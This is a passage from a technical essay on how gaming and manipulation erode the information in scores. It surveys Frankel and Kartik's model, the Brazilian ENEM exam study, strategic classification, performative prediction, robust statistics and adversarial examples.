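|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

A positive correlation ρ between the target and gaming ability slows the loss of information, because the parties who inflate their scores most tend to be those who deserved high scores. As ρ approaches 1, the target nearly determines gaming ability and, as in Spence's case, almost no information is lost. But a moderate correlation does not make a score safe to rely on heavily.

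When the correlation is negative, good and bad parties can end up with the same scores on average. At ρ = −0.5 and a weight of 2, the score has no linear correlation with the target. At higher weights, a higher score indicates a lower target, so a shopper who sorts products by rating would do worse than one who chose at random. R² rises again at these weights, but this helps only a reader who knows that the relationship has reversed.

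### When the measurer wants gaming ability too

All these results assume that the measurer would rather ignore gaming ability. That assumption fits fake reviews better than examinations. A pupil who can prepare hard for a test may also be able to prepare hard for a degree, in which case the university wants to measure some mixture of t and g.

Suppose the university wants to know a mixture of two parts t to one part g, and again let m and both variances be 1, with no correlation between t and g. At a weight of zero, the score depends only on t and explains 0.8 of the variance in the mixture. At a weight of 0.5, x is t + 0.5 g, which matches the mixture's proportions, so R² reaches 1. It then falls to 0.9 at a weight of 1 and 0.64 at a weight of 2. Some manipulation therefore makes the score more informative about the mixture, but too much makes it less informative. When the stakes rise, the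 same scores can become more useful to a reader who wants to know the mixture while becoming less useful to one who wants to know t alone.

Reyes, Riehl and Xu tested this in *Stakes and Signals* (2024), using data on Brazil's national secondary school exam, the ENEM. The government created the exam to monitor schools, so many pupils took it even when they had little to gain from a good mark. From 2009, selective federal universities began to replace their own entrance exams with the ENEM, at different times in different states. About four in five federal university students attend in their home state, so the exam mattered much more to pupils in some states than in others. The study compared changes across states and years among final-year pupils at schools that took part in the exam throughout.

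Raising the exam's stakes from allocating no federal places to allocating all of them widened the gap between private and public school pupils by an estimated 0.11 standard deviations, or about 9%. Private school pupils' marks rose, while public school pupils' marks hardly changed. The same change widened the gap between public schools and private schools with a test-preparation curriculum by an estimated 0.18 standard deviations. This looks like the unequal gaming ability that causes the loss of information in Frankel and Kartik's model.

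Yet the marks became more informative about how students did at university. Among those who enrolled, the correlation between marks and still being enrolled three years later rose by 23%, and the correlation with graduating within five years rose by 62%. The increase was similar among students on the same degree course, so it wasn't only because better marks got people into better universities. The results for wages were inconclusive because most students had barely started work.

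Reyes and colleagues think preparation for the exam reflected, or built up, abilities that students also need at university. Private school pupils improved across a wide range of questions and tended to improve more on the skills that best predicted success at university. Another possibility is that when little was at stake, marks depended partly on which pupils tried. The data contain no measure of effort, so the study cannot rule this out. Frankel and Kartik's model excludes this possibility because t is by definition the score a party gets without incentives.

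The theorem in *Muddled Information* concerns how much a score reveals about what people would have done with nothing at stake. The finding does not contradict it, but does show that this can be the wrong thing to measure. Before the switch, ambitious pupils were already preparing for the universities' own exams, so the study shows the effect of preparation aimed at the ENEM rather than of test preparation in general. It also covers only one exam, in which the easiest way to get a better mark was often to learn something. Marks raised by buying the answers would have been unlikely to predict graduation.

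### Conditions for survival and loss

Information about the target survives manipulation if any of the following holds:

- **The target alone determines how cheap a high score is.** This is Spence's case. It also requires scores with fine enough steps, and expectations that have settled on an equilibrium in which different types choose different scores.
- **Everyone has the same gaming ability.** This assumes that rewards rise in proportion to the score and that nobody reaches a ceiling. The measurer still has to find out how far scores have risen.
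- **The measurer can tell how much each party has manipulated.** Either g is observable, or manipulated scores are so far from honest ones that the two do not overlap.
- **The measurer wants to know about gaming ability as well.** In the linear model with t and g uncorrelated, the score improves until m b matches the ratio in which the measurer values g and t, and gets worse beyond that.

Otherwise, some of the information goes:

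- **Gaming ability varies independently of the target.** The loss grows with m, b and var(g), and shrinks as var(t) grows. The exact formula depends on quadratic costs and proportional rewards, though the general result on higher stakes does not.
- **Parties with lower targets are better at gaming.** If the correlation is negative and the weight high enough, the ranking reverses.
- **Scores pile up at a maximum or a pass mark.** This needs no difference in gaming ability, only that parties can reach the point where the reward stops rising.
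- **More readers start to use the score.** The loss to existing readers assumes that gaming ability varies and that one manipulation pays off with all of them at once.
- **A high score costs everyone the same, whatever their target.** If parties also value the reward equally and start from the same score, they all make the same choice, and the score cannot distinguish them at all.

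## Is manipulation just another kind of distribution shift?

Manipulation is a kind of distribution shift under the broad definition, because the measurer learns a relationship from one set of data and uses it on another. But the new data depend on the measurer's own rule and on what people gain from a good score. Correcting the rule therefore changes the data again, and the usual fixes for distribution shift do not account for this.

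### Reweighting old data

Under covariate shift, where only the distribution of x changes, the measurer can keep using old records by *reweighting* them, which means counting each record more or less heavily according to how common its score has become:

multiplier = share of new population with that score / share of old population with that score

Suppose a university wants to know what proportion of this year's applicants could cope with a course, and has records of how earlier applicants did.

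| Mark | Could cope, in old records | Share of old applicants | Share of new applicants | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 20% | 50% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 60 to 79 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 80 or more | 90% | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |

In the old records, 43% of applicants could cope. After reweighting, the estimate for the new applicants is 64%. This estimate is correct if the new applicants have higher marks because they know more, and a given mark still means what it used to.

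Now suppose the applicants are no better than before, but 30% of them, all typical of the lowest band, have bought the answers and scored 80 or more. The new distribution of marks is the same as in the table, so reweighting again gives 64%, but the true figure is still 43%. Among applicants with 80 or more, the proportion who could cope has dropped from 90% to 48%.

The marks are identical in the two cases, so the university can't tell the cases apart using only marks and old records. It needs either new information about the target or some knowledge of why the marks rose. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) describes the difference in general terms. Work on covariate shift commonly assumes that the features change for outside reasons and that their relation to the outcome stays fixed. Manipulation changes that relation because someone is acting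 on it.

### A cut-off that people can react to

Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*, after a 2015 paper of that name by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. Its opening example is the number of books in a pupil's home, which correlates strongly with success at school. If schools used this number to decide admissions, parents could fill an attic with unread books.

"Strategic Classification" models the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change their features, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. Someone whom the rule would reject makes the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted if that cost is less than acceptance is worth to them, and otherwise changes nothing. The Jury wants its decisions to match what people's original features warranted.

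A version with a single score shows what the Jury can and cannot do. Suppose that candidates deserve to pass if t is at least 1, that an honest score equals t, and that anyone will raise their score x by up to 0.5 to pass. With a cut-off at 1, candidates with t between 0.5 and 1 also pass. If the Jury moves the cut-off to 1.5, only candidates with t of at least 1 can reach it, so all those who deserve to pass do, and nobody else does. However, candidates with t between 1 and 1.5 now have to manipulate their scores to get the result they deserve.

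This repair works only if all candidates can raise x by the same amount. Suppose half the candidates can raise x by 0.5 and the other half cannot raise it. A cut-off at 1 passes some undeserving candidates from the first half, and a cut-off at 1.5 fails some deserving candidates from the second. A cut-off between 1 and 1.5 makes both mistakes. If t is spread evenly from 0 to 2 in each half, every cut-off from 1 to 1.5 misjudges one candidate in eight, so moving the cut-off within that range changes only the mix of mistakes.

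Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone has the same cost function and that the Jury knows it. For one natural family of costs, which includes the price of extra books, they found an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong, though they simulated the gaming with a model of spammers and did not observe real spammers reacting to the rule.

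For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even a locally optimal rule, roughly one that no small change would improve, in every case unless P = PLS, where PLS is a class of local search problems. These are worst-case results, but a single cut-off on a single score is easy to optimize if the measurer knows how people will react.

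### When the rule produces its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalized the problem to any prediction that affects what it predicts. A bank that considers a borrower risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's data then depend on its lending rule, even though the borrower has manipulated nothing. Strategic classification is the special case in which the data change because people respond to the rule for their own benefit.

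If every rule produces its own data, "the best rule" can mean two things:

- A rule is *performatively stable* if no other rule would do better on the data that this rule produces.
- A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule would do better when each is judged on the data that it produces itself.

A measurer who notices that the data have changed will usually retrain, which means fitting a new rule to the latest data, using it, and fitting again when more data arrive. A stable rule is one that retraining leaves alone. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

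sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

*Sensitivity* is the most the data can move per unit of change in the rule. The other two terms describe the loss, which is the penalty for wrong predictions. *Smoothness* is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data change (despite the name, a lower number means a smoother loss). *Curvature* is a lower limit on how sharply the loss bends upwards around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most the left-hand side. If that is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

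In Frankel and Kartik's linear model, repeated refitting can make the weight on the score either settle or swing. If t and g are uncorrelated and both have a variance of 1, a measurer who has been using weight b and refits the rule gets a new weight of 1/(1 + m²b²). With m = 1 and a starting weight of 1, the next weights are 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and they approach the equilibrium of 0.68. With m = 10, they keep alternating between about 0.01 and 0.99. A tiny weight gives people little reason to manipulate, so the next data look clean and the measurer trusts the score again, which leads everyone to manipulate it. In the rounds with a high weight, the average squared error is about 96 times what it would be if the measurer ignored the score. The switch from settling to swinging comes at m = 2.

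In the 2023 version of *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren and colleagues report similar swings in a simulation with three features. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 on its training data and 3,961 once people reacted to it. Retraining reduced the error to 626, but it rose to 4,332 in the next round and was still swinging after a thousand rounds. A rule that accounted for the reaction from the start had an error of about 2.

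Even when retraining settles, it can settle on the wrong rule. Suppose, in the cut-off example, that t is spread evenly from 0 to 2, candidates have equal gaming ability, and scores come in steps of 0.01. With the cut-off at 1, candidates with t between 0.5 and 1 all raise their scores to exactly 1, while every score above 1 still equals the candidate's t. The measurer therefore moves the cut-off to 1.01. The candidates raise their scores to match, and this repeats until the cut-off reaches about 1.25. Candidates who score exactly 1.25 now have a t between 0.75 and 1.25. Half of them deserve to pass, so the measurer sees nothing to gain from failing them all.

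With the cut-off at 1.25, one candidate in eight still passes without deserving to, whereas a cut-off of 1.5 would misjudge nobody. The data collected at 1.25 don't show this, because deserving candidates who could have reached 1.5 had no reason to. Retraining selects a better rule for the existing scores, but the scores would change with the rule. Frankel and Kartik give a similar example in which retraining settles at a weight of 0.7, although 0.6 would be more accurate.

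Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the optimal rule can also be further from the truth than the stable one. The coin has a 70% chance of landing heads if the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70% makes the chance 74%, a forecast of 74% makes it 74.8%, and retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast is exactly right. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower expected squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though it raises the chance of heads to only 77%. The exaggerated forecast does better because it makes the coin more predictable. In strategic classification the target stays fixed, so a rule cannot gain accuracy by making the target more predictable.

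The gap between stable and optimal rules is small if the rule affects the data only weakly and the loss is well behaved. Otherwise, a stable rule can be far from optimal (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, *Outside the Echo Chamber*, 2021). A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), also notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. So if retraining has stopped changing the rule, that is weak evidence that the rule is good.

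### Gaming, improvement and causes

A person who reacts to a rule may also become better at what the measurer cares about. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) call a reaction *gaming* if it changes the prediction but not the target, and *improvement* if it changes both.

Their main example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who find out start contributing more. The extra contributions are improvement if contributing builds skill, but gaming if people contribute because they are already skilled. Records of past applicants could show the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the company has to answer the causal question of whether contributing more would make the same applicant more skilled.

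Miller, Milli and Hardt proved that this difficulty is unavoidable. Anyone with a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could use it to work out which variables cause which, so designing such rules is at least as hard as discovering causes. Intuition is not a safe substitute for finding the causes. For example, evidence cited in their paper suggests that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, even though it sounds as if it would.

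The causal question also determines what kind of shift the measurer faces. Suppose that contributing builds skill, and that the applicants who decide to contribute more are otherwise no different from those who already did. Then a new applicant with fifty contributions is, on average, as skilled as an earlier applicant with fifty. The relation of t to x holds and only the distribution of x has changed, so this is ordinary covariate shift and reweighting works, even though people reacted to the rule for their own benefit. Reweighting fails when x changes without the corresponding change in t.

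A measurer can sometimes improve the target by rewarding a feature that does not cause it. An exam mark does not cause knowledge, but rewarding high marks can still make pupils learn if studying is the easiest way to get them. Miller, Milli and Hardt give a mathematical example in which the rule uses only a consequence of the target, and people still improve if changing a cause and the consequence together takes less effort than changing the consequence alone. The measurer therefore needs to know how much effort each kind of change takes, as well as what causes what.

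*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) treats the problem as two shifts that a learning algorithm has to handle together. People change their features in response to the rule, and their outcomes may then change in response to the features. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects to sorting observable features into causal and non-causal ones. People often change a feature indirectly, through something the measurer cannot see, and the same feature may rise for either kind of reason. An exam mark, for example, can rise through study or through copying. This is a good objection, but the causal question still applies to whatever the pupil did to raise the mark.

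### The Lucas critique

Economists encountered the same problem when they used past data to predict the effects of new policies. The *Lucas critique*, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, is that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adjust their behavior to the policy. It explains the breakdown that Goodhart's law describes, and it suggests a remedy. The policymaker can model what people want, know and are able to do, and work out how they would respond to the new policy, rather than extrapolating from past behavior.

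*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) applies this remedy to prediction. A statistician fits a model to unmanipulated data from one group of people and publishes the model. People in a later group manipulate their features, at a cost the statistician knows. For each candidate rule, the statistician works out how people would manipulate their features, changes the training data to match, and chooses the rule that predicts best on the changed data.

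If the cost depends on the absolute size of the change and is the same for everyone, the correction is simple. Suppose the model adds 0.8 to its prediction for each point of score, and everyone finds it worthwhile to raise their score by 2 points. Every prediction is then 1.6 too high, so the statistician subtracts 1.6 from the intercept and leaves the slope alone. This is the same repair as moving the cut-off from 1 to 1.5.

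If how hard it is to inflate a score depends on the percentage change, people with higher honest scores add more points, and the slope has to fall instead. Suppose the slope in honest data is 0.75 and a published slope of 0.5 would make everyone inflate their score by half. Publishing 0.5 then gives the right predictions, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The statistician has to find the slope and the inflation together, since changing the slope would change the inflation.

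In both cases the predictions are as accurate as they would be with unmanipulated data. But people still spend resources on manipulation that gains them nothing, because anyone who stopped would get a lower prediction than they deserved.

The usual checks may not reveal the bias that comes from ignoring people's reaction to a model. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that *cross-validation*, which fits a model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest, fails to detect this bias. The held-out data come from the same honest group as the fitting data, so the model can pass easily and fail as soon as people know about it.

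### Measuring the reaction

Björkegren and colleagues estimated people's reactions in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. An app recorded how participants used their phones. In some weeks it paid them for one behavior, such as sending texts, so that the researchers could estimate how hard each behavior was to manipulate. Later it paid up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings to people whose phone use resembled that of, say, a high earner. Some participants saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings, while others learned only what the app was trying to detect.

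The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. The researchers also estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Hennessy and Goodhart's correction to the intercept assumes that everyone moves by the same amount, so it would not have been enough here.

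Disclosing the formula reduced accuracy by an average of 17% for standard rules and 6% for rules trained to anticipate manipulation. The experiment assigned the conditions at random, so outside changes over time should not explain the difference. The size of the effect is much less certain. An earlier version of the study reported losses of 23% and 8%. For the two main outcomes, income and intelligence, disclosure raised the typical error of standard rules by only 3%, from $4.22 to $4.36, with about 160 weekly observations in each condition. Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income even before anyone had a reason to change it, so there was little accuracy to lose.

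The online appendix to the latest version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), reports predictions from the researchers' model of behavior. For income, the model predicts that disclosure raises the standard rule's error from $3.57 to $3.88, and the other rule's error by less than a cent. The researchers derived these figures from the estimated costs and did not observe them directly.

They also used the 2023 estimates to simulate a policymaker disclosing a standard rule and repeatedly retraining it. After about four rounds, the rule did nearly as well as the one that anticipated manipulation, but then it got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

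## How much manipulation can a statistical estimate withstand?

Correcting for manipulation usually requires some knowledge of how people react to a rule. Robust statistics, a field that began in the 1960s, does not require this knowledge. Its methods assume a limit on the amount of bad data, but the bad data can take any values.

### Contamination and breakdown

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the standard model in 1964, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (reprinted 1992). Each observation comes from an honest distribution F with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise it comes from a distribution H, which an adversary may choose freely:

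observed distribution = (1 − ε) F + ε H

The measurer wants to estimate something about F, such as its centre, without knowing H or which observations came from it.

The *breakdown point* of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that an adversary must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the idea to Hampel's work in 1968 and 1971. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one sufficiently extreme value can move it any distance. The median has a breakdown point of 50%. Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, notes that this is the highest possible for any estimate that rises by a given amount when every observation rises by that amount.

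Take honest data that are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let 5% of the observations be bad. If the bad ones all lie D above the centre, the mean rises by 0.05 D, which has no limit. The median moves furthest when all the bad data are on one side of it. It then settles at the point b where the honest 95% supply half of all the observations:

0.95 Φ(b) = 0.5

Φ(b) is the share of a standard normal distribution below b, so b is about 0.066. Moving the bad data further out makes no difference.

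On the school test from earlier, marks have a standard deviation of about 11.2 points. If 5% of pupils buy the answers, regardless of how much they know, and get full marks (50 points above average), the mean rises by 2.5 points and the median by about 0.7. The mean would rise further if the test had no maximum mark.

### Why no estimate can do better

Loh shows that 0.066 is also the best possible worst case for estimates that move with the data. A construction in *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a textbook chapter by Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane, shows that no other kind of estimate can do better.

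Draw two normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, one centred at −0.066 and the other at 0.066. If the honest data follow the left curve, the adversary adds bad data where the right curve is higher. If they follow the right curve, the adversary adds bad data where the left one is higher. In both cases, the observed distribution is 0.95 times whichever curve is higher at each point. (The area under the higher curve is about 1.053, so multiplying by 0.95 brings the total back to 1.)

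The measurer sees the same distribution in both cases and so cannot tell which centre is right, even with infinite data. Any single answer is at least 0.066 away from one of the two centres. Bad data can make the two cases look the same because the total variation distance between the two curves is 0.05/0.95, the largest distance that adding 5% of bad data can hide. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the two curves' probabilities for any event.

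With few observations, chance affects the median more than the adversary does. The median's sampling error is about 1.25/√n, which falls to 0.066, the size of the possible bias, at around 360 observations. Beyond that, the possible bias exceeds the sampling error, and collecting more data of the same kind helps little.

An adversary who can replace honest observations does more damage than one who can only add bad ones, because removing low values raises the median in addition to the effect of adding high ones. The table gives the median's largest possible error with unlimited data, in standard deviations. No estimate has a smaller worst-case error in either column.

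| Share of bad data | Bad data added | Honest data replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.066 | 0.126 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| 49% | 2.06 | 2.33 |

A breakdown point of 50% is a poor guide to accuracy. When 40% of the data are manipulated, the median has not broken down, but it can be off by a standard deviation.

The median also has a drawback when nobody cheats, because its variance on normal data is 57% higher than the mean's. Huber proposed a compromise that treats observations near the centre as the mean does and limits the influence of distant ones. With 5% contamination, the best limit under Loh's formulas is about 1.4 standard deviations, and the variance on honest data is then only about 5% higher than the mean's. But Huber's proof that this is the best compromise assumes that the bad data are symmetric around the centre.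 People who game a score mostly want to raise it, so the median's guarantee against one-sided data is more relevant to gamed scores.

### What the adversary knows

Huber's model assumes an *oblivious* adversary, who fixes H before the data are drawn. An *adaptive* adversary sees the honest sample before deciding which observations to change. The difference hardly matters for the median, because the limits for replaced data also hold against an adaptive adversary, apart from sampling error.

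For other estimates, it can matter a great deal whether the adversary sees the sample before corrupting it. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, give the example of estimating how many different values a source produces, if all are equally likely. One way is to count repeats. Among 5,000 draws, a source with a million values produces about 12 matching pairs, and a source with 250,000 values produces about 50. If the adversary may delete 5% of the data, an oblivious one cannot know which values will repeat, but an adaptive one can delete every repeat. That takes about 50 of the 250 permitted deletions, and the two sources then look the same. To defeat the adaptive adversary, the measurer needs a sample roughly proportional to the number of values instead of to its square root.

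Blanc and Valiant proved that any method that works against an oblivious adversary can be made to work against the corresponding adaptive one. The measurer collects a larger sample and applies the method to a random part of it, which the adversary cannot predict. Under the theorem, the larger sample can grow with the fourth power of the original, so collecting it may be impractical. The required size also depends on how many values the adversary can change an observation to. If there are infinitely many, the equivalence can fail. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) constructs a class of distributions that a measurer can learn when an oblivious adversary adds data, but not when an adaptive one does.

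Most people who game a score know their own honest score and perhaps the rule, but not everyone else's scores. A school that sees all its pupils' marks before choosing which to report is closer to an adaptive adversary.

### Many measurements at once

When each observation consists of d measurements, the obvious estimate is the median of each measurement taken separately. If the same 5% of observations are extreme in every measurement, each median moves by 0.066 and the whole estimate moves by 0.066 √d, which is 0.66 for 100 measurements and 6.6 for 10,000.

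The *Tukey median* avoids this because it is central in every direction, including diagonal ones. Its error stays proportional to ε however many measurements there are, but finding it is NP-hard. According to *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024), every method before 2016 either took time that grew exponentially with d or had an error that grew with d. Huber had doubted that theorems and proofs would solve the problem.

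Two groups solved it in 2016, one of which included Diakonikolas, Kamath and Kane. Their method uses the fact that a small share of bad data cannot move the mean far without also adding variance. If 5% of the observations lie a distance D away in the same direction, they move the mean by 0.05 D and add about 0.0475 D² to the variance in that direction. To move the mean by 1, they have to lie 20 away, which raises the variance from 1 to 20. The procedure for normal data is:

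1. Compute the mean and find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance in that direction is not much above 1, report the mean.
3. Otherwise, find a distance in that direction beyond which there are far more observations than a normal distribution would produce, and remove them.
4. Start again with the remaining data.

Each round removes more bad observations than good ones. Apart from sampling error, the final error is at most of order ε √log(1/ε), however many measurements there are. Small shifts can still go undetected, because moving the mean by 0.1 adds only 0.19 to the variance.

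The measurer has to know how much honest data vary. If the measurer knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the unavoidable error is of order √ε instead of ε, because honest data could also include a few extreme values. This is a serious limitation for a new metric with no data from before people had a reason to game it.

### When most of the data are bad

If half the data or more may be bad, no single estimate is safe. The observations might form four well-separated clusters of equal size, one genuine and three that are copies the adversary has moved elsewhere, and nothing in the data would show which one is genuine.

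Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant showed in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) that the measurer can often still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is roughly right. This is called *list-decodable* estimation. The list can be short because each candidate must fit a share of the data at least as large as the honest share, and candidates that are far apart fit mostly different observations. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version of this argument, based on *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017). If a quarter of the data are honest, and at least half of each candidate's share lies closer to it than to any other candidate, there can be at most eight candidates.

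Such a short list gives only a rough answer, however. With an honest share α of normal data, its best candidate can be off by about √log(1/α) standard deviations, up to a constant factor. Chen and colleagues proved that a longer list can achieve any error r, and that its length has to be about

exp(C log²(1/α) / r²)

where C is a constant. The list doesn't get longer as the number of measurements grows, but accuracy is expensive. Halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of 10 candidates becomes a list of 10,000.

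The measurer can then use a few verified observations to choose from the list. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so choosing among 10,000 candidates takes about four times as many as choosing among 10. If the measurer instead ignored the untrusted data and averaged the verified observations, the number needed would be proportional to d, the number of measurements. The untrusted data are therefore valuable mainly when d is large, and for a single score, averaging the verified observations works about as well.

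### When every score moves a little

All these guarantees assume a limit on how many observations are bad. But in Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming, everyone with some gaming ability changes their score, so all the data count as bad, even if nobody has gained more than a hundredth of a point.

Another mismatch is that robust estimates describe the honest population as a whole, while a university has to choose individuals. In the earlier example, the few pupils who bought the answers barely move the median mark, but they fill most of the top 0.1%.

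To deal with small changes to every observation, Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, limit how far the data move. They give the example of hospitals whose different imaging techniques slightly alter every picture of a tissue sample. The usual measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that observations would have to move to turn one distribution into another:

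W₁(P, Q) = min E|x − x′|

The minimum is over all ways of pairing observations x from P with observations x′ from Q. The table shows how the two kinds of limit differ for three changes to normal data with a standard deviation of 1.

| Change | Share of scores changed | Average distance moved | Rise in mean | Rise in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A random 5% gain 20 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
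| Everyone between the centre and 0.22 moves up to just above 0.22 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The last row is the kind of bunching that a pass mark produces, and it moves the median 22 times as far as the mean. If the measurer can limit only the average distance moved, the mean is the safer choice, because it never moves further than that average. No estimate can improve much on this. As Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, point out, everyone might have moved by the same amount in the same direction. For normal data, Chao and Dobriban proved that the sample mean has exactly the smallest possible worst-case squared error, however large the permitted movement. (They limited the root-mean-square distance, not the plain average.)

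The usual advice to replace means with medians is good if a few people cheat a lot, but can be bad if many people cheat slightly. A measurer may well face both problems at once, a case that Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024) studied in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*. They suspected that no fast algorithm could achieve the best possible error for some common kinds of data. One reason for doubt was that a small average movement can include a few large ones, which inflate the variance that the 2016 methods check. Pittas and Pensia proved that those methods still work if the measurer adjusts one setting. The error is then at most a constant multiple of the sum of the usual error from outliers and the permitted average movement.

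A limit on movement also guarantees some informativeness. Let an honest score equal the target t, with a variance of 1, and let s be the standard deviation of the amounts by which people move their scores. Subtracting the average movement from each score predicts t with an error variance of s². The best straight-line prediction must be at least as good, so

R² ≥ 1 − s²

At s = 0.5, the floor is 0.75. Frankel and Kartik's model reaches this floor when the weight is 0.5, m and both variances are 1, and the correlation between the target and gaming ability is −0.5. The floor therefore cannot be raised without further assumptions. If s is 1 or more, the guarantee rules nothing out.

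### Choosing a rule for the worst nearby distribution

*Distributionally robust optimization* uses a limit on movement to choose a decision rule. The measurer considers every distribution Q within some distance r of the data P, and picks the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest:

min over rules of ( max over Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ r of E_Q[loss] )

If the rule is later applied to data from one of these distributions, its expected loss cannot exceed the worst case the measurer has already calculated. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) compares the set to all the distributions that would pass a goodness-of-fit test against the sample. It also explains that KL divergence is a poor choice of distance here because a set built around the sample with it excludes every continuous distribution, including the true one if it is continuous.

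A small example shows what the method does to a score. A measurer predicts the target as b times the score, with b above zero, and wants a small average absolute error. Moving a score by r changes the prediction by b × r, so the worst case adds b × r to the average error. The measurer therefore minimizes

average error + b × r

which favours a lower weight. If r is large enough, the best weight is zero and the measurer ignores the score.

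The value of r is fixed in advance, but the distance people move when gaming a metric depends on its weight. In the linear model, doubling b doubles everyone's movement, so a set that is large enough at one weight may be too small at a higher one. The guarantee would then no longer hold, and the original data would not show this. The method can also be too cautious, because it protects against the movements that most harm accuracy, whereas people move in whatever direction raises their own scores.

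### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, the change to a picture is too small for a person to notice. This is also manipulation, because the classifier's score changes while the target, what the picture shows, stays the same. Here the limit applies to how far each input can move instead of to the average movement.

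Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. For example, a classifier might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and report a cat if the total is above zero. Suppose a picture of something else has a total of −1, and someone raises every pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every other pixel by 0.02. This adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 to the total, bringing it to 1, so the classifier reports a cat. Random changes of the same size would typically move the total by only about 0.02, so a test with random noise would not reveal the weakness.

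In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an influential explanation of adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They considered a label y that is either 1 or −1, and features f(x), which are numbers computed from the input and scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is *useful* if E[y f(x)] > 0, so that it correlates with the label.
- A feature is *robustly useful* if E[min y f(x + δ)] > 0, where the minimum is over every change δ that the attacker may make.

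The number of books in a pupil's home, the opening example of strategic classification, illustrates the difference. Suppose the scaled number averages 0.3 among pupils who do well and −0.3 among those who do badly, so that y f(x) averages 0.3. If families can change the number by up to 0.1, the worst-case average is 0.2 and the feature is robustly useful. If they can change it by up to 0.5, the worst-case average is −0.2, and the feature is useful only as long as families don't change the number in response.

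Ilyas and colleagues argued that image classifiers rely on many features that are useful but not robust. In one experiment, they altered each training picture slightly so that a classifier mistook it for the next class on a list, then relabelled it as that class, so every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new classifier trained only on these pictures correctly identified 44% of ordinary test pictures in ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. The small alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

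Later work narrowed this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learned nothing useful, so some of them are just bugs. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that the non-robust features were much less useful to models trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They concluded that these features are more like shortcuts suited to one kind of training than general properties of the pictures.

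### Does Goodhart's law need an adversary?

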